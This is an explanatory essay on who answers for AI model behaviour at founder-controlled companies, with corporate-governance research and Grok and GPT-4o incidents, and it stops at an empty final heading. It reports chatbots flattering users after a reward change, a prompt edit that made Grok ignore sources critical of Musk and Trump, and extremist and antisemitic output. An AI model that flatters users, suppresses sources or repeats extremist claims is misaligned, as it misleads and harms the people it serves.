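# Who answers for an AI model's behavior when founders control the company

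## Deciding how a model behaves and answering for it

A large language model is a program that generates text and, increasingly, carries out tasks on a computer when a user asks it to. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok run on these models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and by November xAI went by SpaceX Super Intelligence. These companies decide what their models refuse, how blunt or flattering their tone is and which sources they rely on, and they often revise those decisions.

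When a revision does harm, several people have usually contributed to it: the engineer who wrote it, the manager who asked for it, the executive who allowed its release, and perhaps a founder whose opinions everyone at the company knows. Which of them must answer for it depends partly on how the company works and partly on company law. At several AI companies, founders hold enough votes that outside shareholders cannot overrule them. Replacing the chief executive, the usual way to hold one accountable for a failure, may then require the founder's consent.

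### How a company changes a model's behavior

A *model change* is any alteration that affects a model's output. The main ways to make one differ greatly in speed, in the number of people needed, and in the evidence left for later investigators. The entries below are rough, and practice varies between companies.

| What changes | Time to take effect | People involved | Usual record |
|---|---|---|---|
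| Training data | Weeks to months | Dozens | Datasets, training logs, saved copies of the model |
| Training rewards | Days to weeks | One or more teams | Run settings, test results |
| System prompt | Minutes | As few as one | Edit history, if the company keeps one |
| Filters | Minutes for a rule, days for a retrained classifier | A few | Rule list or classifier version |
| Product features and defaults | Hours to days | A product team | Code history, sometimes release notes |
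| Decision to release | Hours to days after approval | One person or a committee decides, many carry it out | Test reports, approval, sometimes a public safety report |

Changing a model's training data is a slow way to change its behavior and cannot fix an unwanted answer by the next day. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, engineers show a model trillions of fragments of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next fragment well. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model with 32 billion parameters, reports about 47 days for pretraining and its attached stages and another 9 for later training, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The choice of text affects how a model behaves as well as what it knows. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that training a model on text about AI behaving well or badly can lead the model to behave that way.

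Post-training is quicker and aims more directly at behavior. Engineers first show the model examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning). Then they have it write replies, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely (reinforcement learning). Whoever sets the scoring rule, or reward, strongly influences how the finished model behaves. In *Glasseek* (2026), a search agent with 9 billion parameters needed about 15 hours of fine-tuning and 48 of reinforcement learning. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that post-training a model with 375 billion parameters took 13.3 days, excluding pauses between stages.

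The K2 Team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also left about as full a record as anyone has, and far more than most developers publish. It released its training logs and 380 saved copies of its models, and it distinguished deliberate human changes to a training run from automatic restarts after a fault. It names eleven core contributors to the pretraining data and thirty to the post-training data, and marks who led each area. But it links these people to areas of work, not to particular choices. For example, the new model scored higher than its predecessor on handling harmless requests without needless refusals (0.80 against 0.64) but lower on resisting attempts to trick it (0.92 against 0.97). An outsider cannot tell from a list of contributors who chose that trade-off, or whether anyone did.

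Sometimes a model behaves in a way that nobody at the company chose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to the model GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI found that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of public bodies, calls this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders struggle to work out who did what.

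One person may be able to change a model's behavior by editing its system prompt, the plain-language instructions that the company places before every user's message. Such an edit requires no training. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors, describes the system prompt as product teams' main means of control. Editing it can also be faster than replacing the model. To reduce GPT-4o's flattery, staff changed its system prompt late on a Sunday night, then on Monday began restoring the earlier model, which took around 24 hours. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), an xAI cofounder said that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. In May, as Neowin (2025) reported, xAI said that an edit made at about 3:15 in the morning had bypassed its review.

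Outsiders rarely see such edits. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, note that most providers keep their prompts confidential and that companies often use quick edits as reactive fixes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces a series of edits made to one of Grok's prompts in a single week. The company itself may have a good record. If engineers track prompts in version history, as they do code, the company will have the old text, the new text, the time and an account name for each edit. It will not necessarily have a record of the phone call or hallway remark that led to the edit, which is often what matters in deciding who is responsible.

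A change to a model's instructions can take effect quickly without being made hastily. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes an instruction that told Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to keep replies short. Staff tested the instruction for several weeks, shipped it on April 16 and withdrew it on April 20, after wider tests had shown a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every such edit and has built tools that make edits easier to review and audit. Even so, the wording of an instruction doesn't guarantee the behavior. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve, so whoever wrote a bad instruction may not have foreseen what it would do.

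Filters are separate programs that check a request or a draft reply and block what they catch. Product features also affect how a model behaves, even when nobody thinks of them as changing the model. In March 2026, to cut waiting times, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code does before it replies. Users complained that it had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision on April 7.

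At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic's share prospectus leaves it unclear who has the final say. A release decision can go against the people who know the model best. OpenAI launched the flattering update because the automated tests and the trial with a small group of users looked good, although some of its expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off.

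### Formal and real decision rights

A *decision right* is the power to settle a question, such as whether an edited prompt goes live. Company rules may give that power to one person while another person's wishes prevail. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". They find a gap between the two at every level of a company. Shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

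Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If the boss learns, she picks her own favorite; otherwise she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the boss finds out one time in ten and the subordinate nine times in ten, the subordinate's choice prevails 81 percent of the time, even though the boss has the right to overrule every proposal.

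Overload and urgency both lower *E*, and an edit made at three in the morning is very urgent work. But the boss also chooses *E*. In the model, she weighs the effort of finding out against the gain from getting her way, so her ignorance can be a choice, which weakens "nobody told me" as a defense.

The founder of an AI company fits this model of authority imperfectly. In it, real authority goes to whoever knows more, which for the wording of a prompt is the engineer. But a founder can also have real authority through the power to end careers. Staff who know what the founder wants, and remember what happened to the last person who ignored it, may act on it without being instructed to. Real authority is then split between the founder, who decides what the AI model should stop saying, and the engineer, who decides how to make it stop.

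### Votes, directors and public benefit

Shareholders own a company but mostly do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and they vote directly only on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. Each share ordinarily carries one vote. In a company with *dual-class shares*, one class, typically held by the founders, carries more votes per share than the class sold to the public, so a founder can sell much of the company and still win shareholder votes.

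A *controlling shareholder* is a person or group with enough votes, alone or combined with other influence, to direct the company. Anthropic's founders, for instance, kept 50.1 percent of the voting power on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026, Stokel-Walker reports, although a separate trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Where no such trust exists, the board's formal right to dismiss a founder may have little effect, because the founder can replace the board first.

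A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. The directors' duty doesn't give the affected public a vote or determine who inside the company may change a prompt.

### What "answering for" a decision can mean

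To "answer for" a model's behavior can mean at least four things, and people tend to switch between them in public argument. The mildest is explaining the behavior. Bovens defines *accountability* as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum and may face consequences. A forum is a person or body that can ask questions and pass judgment. His definition requires that consequences be possible, even if the forum imposes none. A company that publishes an account of its own mistake, when and how it chooses, has been open but is not yet accountable. Its openness helps a forum judge what happened, but accountability still requires a forum.

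The second meaning is losing office. This includes dismissing an engineer as well as removing a chief executive or director, and the power to do it usually lies inside the company. The other two come from outside the company. A court may order someone to pay for a harm, and a criminal court may impose a fine or a prison sentence. Both are forms of *liability*, the legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. It matters a great deal whether a person or the company is liable, because when the company pays, all its shareholders bear the cost, including those who had no say.

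Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the organization as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by what they did. He finds the last far more adequate morally, because it rests on actual contribution rather than formal position. It is also the most demanding, since the forum needs evidence of who did what. Making the person at the top answer avoids the search for evidence and, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, gives that person a reason to raise *E*. But that person will sometimes have to answer for something they had no part in.

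### An invented case

In a hypothetical company, the founder is also chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes. The founder complains on a social network that the company's chatbot gives cowardly answers about politics. A manager forwards the post to an engineer and asks, "Can we do something about this?" Company rules require a second person to review every edit to the system prompt, but the engineer's account can publish without a review. That night, the engineer adds a line telling the model not to hold back. By morning, the chatbot has produced insults about an ethnic group and accused a private citizen of a crime. The company removes the line, announces that an employee made an unauthorized change, and fires the engineer.

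It is easy to tell who changed the prompt, but who directed the change depends on facts that the edit history won't contain. If the founder complains about the chatbot every day and staff normally carry on as before, then the engineer or the manager acted on their own initiative. But if each of the last three complaints led to a new prompt by morning, then this one worked as an instruction, and everyone involved, including the founder, had reason to know it. If either the founder or the manager admitted that the founder had called the manager at midnight, that would settle the matter.

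More people could have stopped the edit than took part in it. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that when the people who make decisions do not bear the financial risk, organizations limit the damage by having some people initiate and implement decisions and others ratify and monitor them. Here the founder or the manager initiated the change and the engineer implemented it. Nobody ratified it, and users were the first to monitor it. The manager could have insisted on review, and whoever set the account permissions could have made it unavoidable. The founder could have told staff that changes needed review even when the complaint came from the top. The board could have asked, long before that night, who could change the prompt alone.

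The company dismissed only the engineer. That is not obviously unjust, since the engineer broke a rule and harm followed. But if the dismissal closed the question of who else was responsible, it begins to look like scapegoating. The company gave a one-sentence explanation. If the citizen the chatbot accused sues, the company may have to pay damages.

Responsibility reaches the right person only if that person had the real authority to decide and someone else can impose a consequence on them. The engineer can easily be made to face consequences but had only part of the authority, having chosen the words but perhaps not the aim. The founder may well have had the authority to decide. The board is the obvious body to impose a consequence on the founder, but the founder's votes elect its members, so any consequence would probably have to come from a court, a regulator or an arrangement that the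 founder cannot undo.

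## When a dismissal makes a scapegoat

A company that fires someone after a public failure may be punishing the person responsible, or it may be looking for somebody to take the blame. In a *scapegoat dismissal*, a company removes someone to settle the blame for a failure that the person did not cause or could not have prevented. A company that lays off a blameless engineer to save money may be treating the engineer badly, but this isn't a scapegoat dismissal, because the purpose isn't to settle blame.

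Whether a dismissal makes someone a scapegoat depends largely on which failure the company treats it as resolving. In the invented case, firing the engineer over that night's edit was not scapegoating, since the engineer could have prevented it. But if the company also treated the engineer's departure as the end of a general habit of obeying the founder's complaints, the engineer would be a scapegoat for that habit.

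### Departures that look alike

A dismissal is deserved when the person caused the failure, could have prevented it, and did something serious enough to justify losing the job. It is still deserved if more senior people escape punishment, although that is a good reason to complain.

Someone who resigns in protest usually blames those who stay. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such a resignation from a firing because the company writes the announcement. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, sorted chief executives' departures by the reasons given in press releases and news coverage. They warn that a firm may obscure the real reason to let the executive save face or to keep relations friendly. What the departing person says at the time is better evidence than the word "resigned" in a press release, though that person also has a reputation to protect.

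A board may also replace an executive to show investors that the company will behave differently. It can do so without claiming that the departing executive was at fault. *Of Scapegoats and Signals* (Gangloff, Connelly and Shook, 2015) examined changes of chief executive at companies that had corrected materially false accounts. It used an event study, which compares a share's price movement around an announcement with the movement otherwise expected. Investors reacted positively, by 3.85 percent, when companies hired an outsider. They reacted worst when the company appointed an interim chief or named no successor.

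Gangloff and colleagues predicted that a company could reassure investors either by scapegoating or by signaling change, and that a halfway approach would work less well. Their results generally supported this. But a share price measures whether investors feel reassured, and they may feel reassured even when the wrong person leaves. Their reaction to a successor also depends on the type of failure. Connelly, Shook and colleagues (2021) report that investors welcome outsiders after a failure of either competence or integrity. They are indifferent to insiders and interim chiefs after a failure of competence, but after a failure of integrity they welcome interim chiefs and frown on insiders. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result on interim chiefs, so boards can't rely on either finding as a rule.

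### Tests for an outsider

An outsider can begin by asking whether the failure would have happened without what the dismissed person did. Having published a bad prompt counts for less if three colleagues had received the same request and any of them would have published something similar by morning.

The person must also have had the authority to stop the failure in practice. A right to object counts for little if using it would have gotten the person fired. It also matters what the person knew at the time and what someone in that job should have known. A written warning from before the failure is about the best evidence an accused employee can have.

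The remaining test is whether the practice stops after the dismissal. If the same kind of failure recurs under a replacement, its cause probably lay elsewhere. Outsiders can apply this test without information from inside the company, but it takes time and can also wrongly implicate the person dismissed. If a company fires an engineer and tightens its review process in the same week, the new process may be the only reason the failures stop.

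Sometimes the failures would have stopped without a dismissal, a problem also found in research on baseball. In 1963 the sociologist Grusky studied sixteen professional teams over 1921–41 and 1951–58 and found that teams that changed managers more often did worse, which could mean that changing managers disrupts a team. William Gamson and Norman Scotch replied in *Scapegoating in Baseball* (1964) that the manager may have little influence on results either way. On their account, losing streaks lead to firings, which are rituals that let the owners and fans feel that somebody has done something. Teams also tend to fire managers at a low point, from which results would often recover under the old manager. Likewise, a chatbot that insults people one night will probably do better the following week, whether or not anyone has left the company.

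In *Managers of Financially Distressed Firms*, Khanna and Poulsen (1995) examined whether managers blamed for a company's financial distress had done anything wrong. They studied companies that filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganizing under court protection, and compared their managers' decisions over the three preceding years with decisions at companies that had performed better. The two groups had acted very similarly, and on average investors did not regard either group's decisions as reducing the company's value. The market also did not respond positively when the failing companies replaced their managers, whether with insiders or outsiders. Khanna and Poulsen conclude that managers blamed for financial distress are serving as scapegoats.

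However, this result is an average, so some of the managers may really have been at fault. The method also assumes that investors can recognize a bad decision when a company announces it, and a decision that is sensible at a healthy company may be reckless at a weak one. The study is good evidence that companies in trouble often blame managers who did nothing unusual, but it cannot show that any particular manager was blameless.

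### Who leaves when the founder stays

Power inside a company affects who takes the blame. Warren Boeker's *Power and Managerial Dismissal* (1992), a study of semiconductor companies, found that when results were poor, powerful chief executives tended to keep their jobs while the managers below them lost theirs.

The same thing happens around founders in accounting scandals. Leone and Liu (2010), in *Accounting Irregularities and Executive Turnover in Founder-Managed Firms*, studied 96 newly public companies with accounting irregularities and a control sample of similar companies. Among chief executives, 49 percent of non-founders left, compared with 29 percent of founders. The chief financial officer, who is responsible for the accounts, was more likely to leave if the chief executive was a founder.

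Press reports of the study differ on how much more likely finance chiefs were to leave under founders. The trade magazine CFO reported that where the chief executive survived, about 60 percent left under founders and about 30 percent under others. The accounting news site Going Concern reported that 18 percent stayed under founders and 46 percent under others, which implies 82 and 54 percent left. The gap is roughly 30 percentage points in both versions.

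Leone and Liu found that whether the chief executive had an MBA or accounting experience explained none of the difference, so founders' finance chiefs don't seem to be more often to blame because founders know less about accounting. Fired finance chiefs from founder-managed companies were also less likely than others to face enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, and more likely to find another job. This suggests that regulators and later employers, whose motives differed from the board's, thought them less culpable. It is the best evidence in this research that boards had picked the wrong person, although the SEC does not pursue everyone who deserves it.

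The firing of Bradley Harris, finance chief of the property company GMH, illustrates the problem. According to CFO magazine, Harris sent the board a memo in 2006 raising concerns about pressure from the boss to take aggressive accounting positions. The audit committee concluded that there was no wrongdoing. The company then decided, on the same day, to restate its earnings and fire Harris. Harris does well on the knowledge test, having warned the board in writing before being fired.

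Leone and Liu think that boards feel they must fire someone after an irregularity and that a founder costs more to replace. Going Concern adds that the chief executive's stock ownership was not a significant factor. The founders in this sample therefore seem to have kept their jobs because directors thought them valuable, not because they could outvote everyone. A founder with a voting majority is protected both by being valuable to the directors and by having the votes.

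A finance chief who takes part in a fraud is more than a scapegoat, but the reason for taking part matters. *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (Feng, Ge, Luo and Shevlin, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) examines material manipulations that came to light between 1982 and 2005. The finance chiefs at these companies had no stronger share-based incentives than finance chiefs elsewhere, but the chief executives had stronger incentives and more power. SEC enforcement documents also more often described the chief executive as orchestrating the manipulation.

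Finance chiefs had also left these companies at an unusually high rate in the three years *before* the manipulation. Feng and the other researchers interpret this as a sign that finance chiefs could lose their jobs for refusing the chief executive. If they are right, an executive may be dismissed early for refusing or later for having agreed. Dismissing one compliant subordinate would then achieve little, since the chief executive could keep replacing people until someone complied.

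Some finance chiefs' careers suffer after a fraud even when there is no finding against them. *Who's to blame for financial fraud?*, an article in the University of Delaware's UDaily, describes research by Amanda Convery and colleagues on frauds between 2005 and 2014. In about a third of cases, the authorities had not implicated the finance chief. These executives still left their jobs more often than finance chiefs at companies of similar size, performance and industry, and they found it harder to get new jobs once the fraud became public. Some had exposed the fraud themselves. Convery's team could not tell which executives were innocent and which had evaded justice. But a finance chief certifies the accounts and must maintain systems that catch fraud, so some who knew nothing about the fraud had still failed at their job.

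### Whether control protects the person who holds it

Founders also have some protection from dismissal for ordinary poor performance. *Founder Involvement in CEO Turnover* (Kowalewski, Majda-Kariozen and Socha, 2019) examined 484 changes of chief executive between 2000 and 2015 and found that boards were less likely to fire a poorly performing founder than a poorly performing outsider. Chief executives were also less likely to be fired for poor results when a founder sat on the executive or supervisory board. Family control can offer similar protection. In *Governance with Poor Investor Protection* (2002), a study of Italian companies, the economist Paolo Volpin found that top executives from the controlling family lost their posts less often, and that their departures depended less on performance.

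The best contrary evidence comes from Aran and colleagues, who compared 79 venture-backed American dual-class companies that went public between 2002 and 2020 with 158 similar companies that had a single class of shares. By July 2025, the chief executive had resigned or been replaced, without a sale of the company, at 38 percent of the dual-class companies and 39 percent of the others. They also estimated that 66 percent of all departures at dual-class companies and 59 percent at the others would not have happened if the company had done well, a difference that could easily be chance.

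Chief executives with high-vote shares can evidently be removed, but most of these executives did not strictly control their companies. They held 25.6 percent of the votes on average, less than the venture investors' combined 37 percent, and only 11 of the 79 had a majority just after the company went public. Aran and colleagues found no sign that chief executives with more votes were safer from dismissal after poor returns, but eleven cases are too few to say much about founders whom nobody can outvote. A scandal, unlike poor returns, may also not cost the founder money. And a founder who steps down as chief executive may keep control of the company by staying on as chair and keeping most of the votes.

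Chinese listed companies make it possible to study the controller separately from the chief executive. *CEO accountability for corporate fraud* (Chen, Cumming and colleagues, 2016) covers 409 fraud enforcement cases from 1999 to 2008 and matches each company with one of similar size in the same industry and year. The state was the controlling shareholder at many of these companies, and until a reform that began in 2005 it could not trade its shares on the market. A fall in the share price after a fraud therefore cost the state little. State-controlled companies were less likely than others to replace the chief executive after an enforcement action. They became more likely to replace the chief executive once the reform allowed the state to sell its shares, especially where the state had agreed to the change quickly or on generous terms.

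So a controller may be willing to hold a chief executive to account when ignoring fraud is expensive. Having a controller may even be better than having none. *The bright side of controlling owners in emerging markets* (Gao, He and Qu, 2024) found more fraud among Chinese listed companies without a controlling owner than among those with one between 2004 and 2019. But this protection depends on the controller and the chief executive being different people, because a founder who is both would have to decide on their own dismissal.

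A regulator may look into a company even when its board does not. According to *Patrolling the Securities Laws*, the SEC's enforcement division was 18 percent more likely to open a confidential investigation into a company run by its founder than into an average company. Yet shareholders were less likely to sue founder-run companies than companies with other chief executives. An investigation brings in someone the founder did not appoint, though it is not itself a penalty.

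Applying these findings to AI companies takes some guesswork. Restatements and enforcement actions are dated, official events, and researchers can collect hundreds of them. There is no equivalent for harmful chatbot output, and companies decide for themselves which episodes to acknowledge. The studies also count departures of chief executives and finance chiefs, which listed companies announce. An engineer or a product manager can leave without anyone outside noticing, so the people most likely to take the blame for a prompt don't appear in the data.

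Product recalls are a closer comparison than false accounts. *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* reports that companies were more likely to replace their chief executives after recalling dangerous products, particularly when the recall was proactive and offered extensive remedies. That gives some reason to expect chief executives to face consequences when users are harmed. But the law requires companies to recall dangerous products, and recalls are public, whereas a company can withdraw a bad prompt without telling anyone. None of this research can show that a particular AI founder ordered a change, or that a particular engineer took the blame for it.

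### The moral crumple zone

The studies so far concern choices that boards and executives make about people. Blame can also fall on the wrong person because of how work is divided between a machine and its operators. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

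One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and misleading readings led the operators to shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had earlier ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

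In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They responded badly. But Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on that aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish points out that American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the computer does.

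Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a computerized radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has investigated. Chatbot scandals fit that description well, since screenshots spread within hours and the company usually wants to explain itself the same day.

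An engineer who writes prompts is in some ways like Elish's operators. The engineer is the person closest to the failure and cannot be sure how a model will respond to a new line of text. Other people trained the model and chose its safeguards. Blaming the engineer also protects the product, because a company that says an employee misused the controls implies that the chatbot works properly.

The comparison is poor in other ways. The Air France pilots had little more than four minutes to deal with an emergency they had not created. An engineer who edits a prompt usually starts the sequence of events, can test the text first, and may be able to reverse the edit in minutes. That makes the engineer partly a designer, and designers are among the people Elish says the public overlooks. A dismissal may also mainly protect a founder rather than the technology, in which case ordinary scapegoating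 describes it better. Someone who asks a chatbot an innocent question and is then told they prompted it badly may resemble the pilots more than the engineer does.

### The case for firing the subordinate

Subordinates sometimes cause failures. An engineer may ignore a clear rule or hide a test result, and even a founder with absolute voting control may not know about it. Assuming that the founder is behind every bad prompt is as careless as assuming that the engineer acted alone, and it gives engineers an excuse whenever their employer is domineering.

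Firing someone can do some good. It removes a person colleagues can no longer trust with the controls, and it shows everyone else that skipping review has consequences. Even penalizing people who did not know about a failure may help. A finance chief who expects to suffer for other people's fraud has reason to look for it, and the manager of a prompt team might check permissions more often for the same reason.

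This argument works only if people can avoid the penalty by behaving well. When a company dismisses an engineer for bypassing review, other engineers learn to use the review. But dismissing an engineer for carrying out the founder's wishes does nothing to make the founder more careful. Other engineers learn to ask for instructions in writing, which is useful, but they also have a reason to leave.

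Whether replacing people prevents a repeat is also uncertain. *Can Management Turnover Restore the Financial Statement Credibility of Restating Firms?* examined whether companies that replaced their chief executive or finance chief immediately after correcting their accounts avoided another correction. Its results supported earlier research which found that changes at the top brought instability and less reliable accounting information. Companies with deeper problems may replace more people, so the new executives are not necessarily to blame for what goes wrong later. But a board that fires someone without changing the review process has little reason to expect better accounts, or better prompts, afterward.

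## Who was blamed in documented incidents

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, runs it, and often complains in public about the answers its chatbot Grok gives. xAI is therefore the closest real match for the invented company whose founder disliked cowardly answers. Grok has also failed badly several times since the start of 2025, so we can compare incidents.

Evidence about who directed a change varies in quality. Here, a claim about who directed a change is *documented* when it rests on a person's own published words or on a text that anyone can check. It is *reported* when journalists learned it from people in a position to know, who are often anonymous. It is *alleged* when it comes from an opponent in a lawsuit or from a critic's inference. When a company denies a claim, only the fact that it issued the denial is documented.

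### Two edits blamed on employees

In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's publicly readable system prompt that instructed the chatbot to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Grok followed the instruction for a short time. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its engineering chief, said on X that an employee had made the edit thinking it would help. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as adding that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." xAI reversed the edit after users pointed it out. It did not name the employee or announce a dismissal.

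The only documented evidence about Musk's role is Babuschkin's statement that "Elon was not involved at any point," and Nolan reports nothing that contradicts it. The denial is plausible. A week earlier, users had shared screenshots in which Grok said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called that a "really terrible and bad failure," and the company patched it. An employee who had just seen that fix could easily have decided to fix another insult to Musk without an order from him, by guessing what he would want.

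By the tests for a scapegoat, this employee did cause the failure and could have prevented it. It is less clear whether they broke a rule, since Babuschkin complained only that they had not asked for confirmation. Whoever let one person publish to the live prompt also contributed, and the remark about OpenAI drew attention from that arrangement to a newcomer's background. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because the open prompt had let users catch the line. That is partly fair, but it means the public was reviewing changes to the prompt after they went live.

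The same kind of failure happened again within three months. For several hours on May 14, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that white farmers there are victims of racial persecution. Late the next day, xAI blamed an early-morning edit, which it called "an unauthorized modification." It said the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies and "core values." Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that xAI did not say who had made the edit. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

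Musk was born in South Africa and often shares claims of this kind. Platformer notes that he posted several more after the incident. These posts document his opinion, but they don't show that he gave anyone an instruction. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, which summarizes a newspaper analysis that is otherwise critical of Musk, also says that one staff member added the text unilaterally. xAI may be the original source of that claim too. A lone employee is still the best-supported explanation for May, partly because it comes from xAI, the only party with the edit history.

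Under the knowledge test, whoever was responsible for access to Grok's prompt also seems to be at fault. A public incident in February had shown xAI that one person could change what Grok told millions of people. By May the company had a review process for prompt changes, but an employee got around it. xAI then promised to tighten the checks, publish its prompts and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In effect, it admitted that the process had been weak, but it did not blame anyone for the weakness.

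xAI did not name the employee. This may have been kind, since strangers would surely have harassed them. But an anonymous employee cannot dispute the company's account, and outsiders cannot find out whether anyone asked for the edit. xAI said it had conducted a thorough investigation, but it published no finding on whether the employee had acted on a request. It could have published one without naming anyone.

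### Musk's complaints and the antisemitic posts

Musk had complained publicly about Grok for weeks before the July 2025 posts. In June, Grok produced a reply stating that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Fortune (2025) reports that on June 21 he asked X users to reply with "divisive facts for @Grok training," meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true." On July 4 he announced that "we have improved @Grok significantly."

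That weekend, xAI added instructions to the system prompt for Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday, July 8, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and recommending Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with Jews. It also claimed to have identified a woman in a video, said she was celebrating the deaths of children in that month's Texas floods, and made an antisemitic remark about her surname. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* found what appeared to be the same video online as early as 2021. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday, and Grok stopped giving public text answers that afternoon.

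This time xAI blamed a software update rather than an employee. In a statement late that Friday, described in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said the update contained "deprecated code" that had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in existing posts on X. It said the code had been active for 16 hours and was unrelated to the underlying language model. Musk had already given a different explanation, that Grok was too compliant with users and too eager to be manipulated.

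These explanations can all be partly true. Neo-Nazi accounts did goad Grok, which is easy to do with a chatbot that copies the tone of the posts around it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not precisely understand their prompts and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material. But according to The Decoder, on July 15 xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, and the article describes no similar outburst afterward. That gives some support to xAI's claim that the old code mattered. It also shows that someone at the company still wanted Grok to be politically incorrect a week after the scandal.

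Musk's role in the change to Grok's instructions is difficult to establish. It is documented that he asked for politically incorrect material and that the phrase "politically incorrect" appeared in the instructions about two weeks later. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune that the change had "all the fingerprints of Elon's involvement." This is an inference, so it counts as an allegation. A separate Fortune article (2025) said it was unclear whether Musk was driving the prompt changes at all. Neither article reports that Musk ordered anyone to write that line.

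The New York Times put the same 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, which showed the effect of the instructions. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, by July 11 the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, though Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. Some of the edits directly followed complaints from Musk. A version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so the slant on X came from editorial decisions that somebody at xAI had made.

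A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation." Musk said he would "fix that by morning," according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Grok then answered the same question with low fertility rates, a frequent concern of Musk's.

This evidence is incomplete, because reporters notice complaints that lead to a new prompt and nobody keeps a list of the ones that staff ignored. The timing also can't show whether Musk approved any wording. It is fair to conclude that he set the direction of Grok's political shift that summer, because he said so himself. Nobody has produced evidence that he wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and it would be unfair to conclude that he did. He can reasonably be asked to answer for the direction he set, and for whether staff had enough time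 and freedom to test the changes they made to achieve it. Someone decided to release the update, so blaming "deprecated code" leaves out both responsibilities.

### Linda Yaccarino's departure

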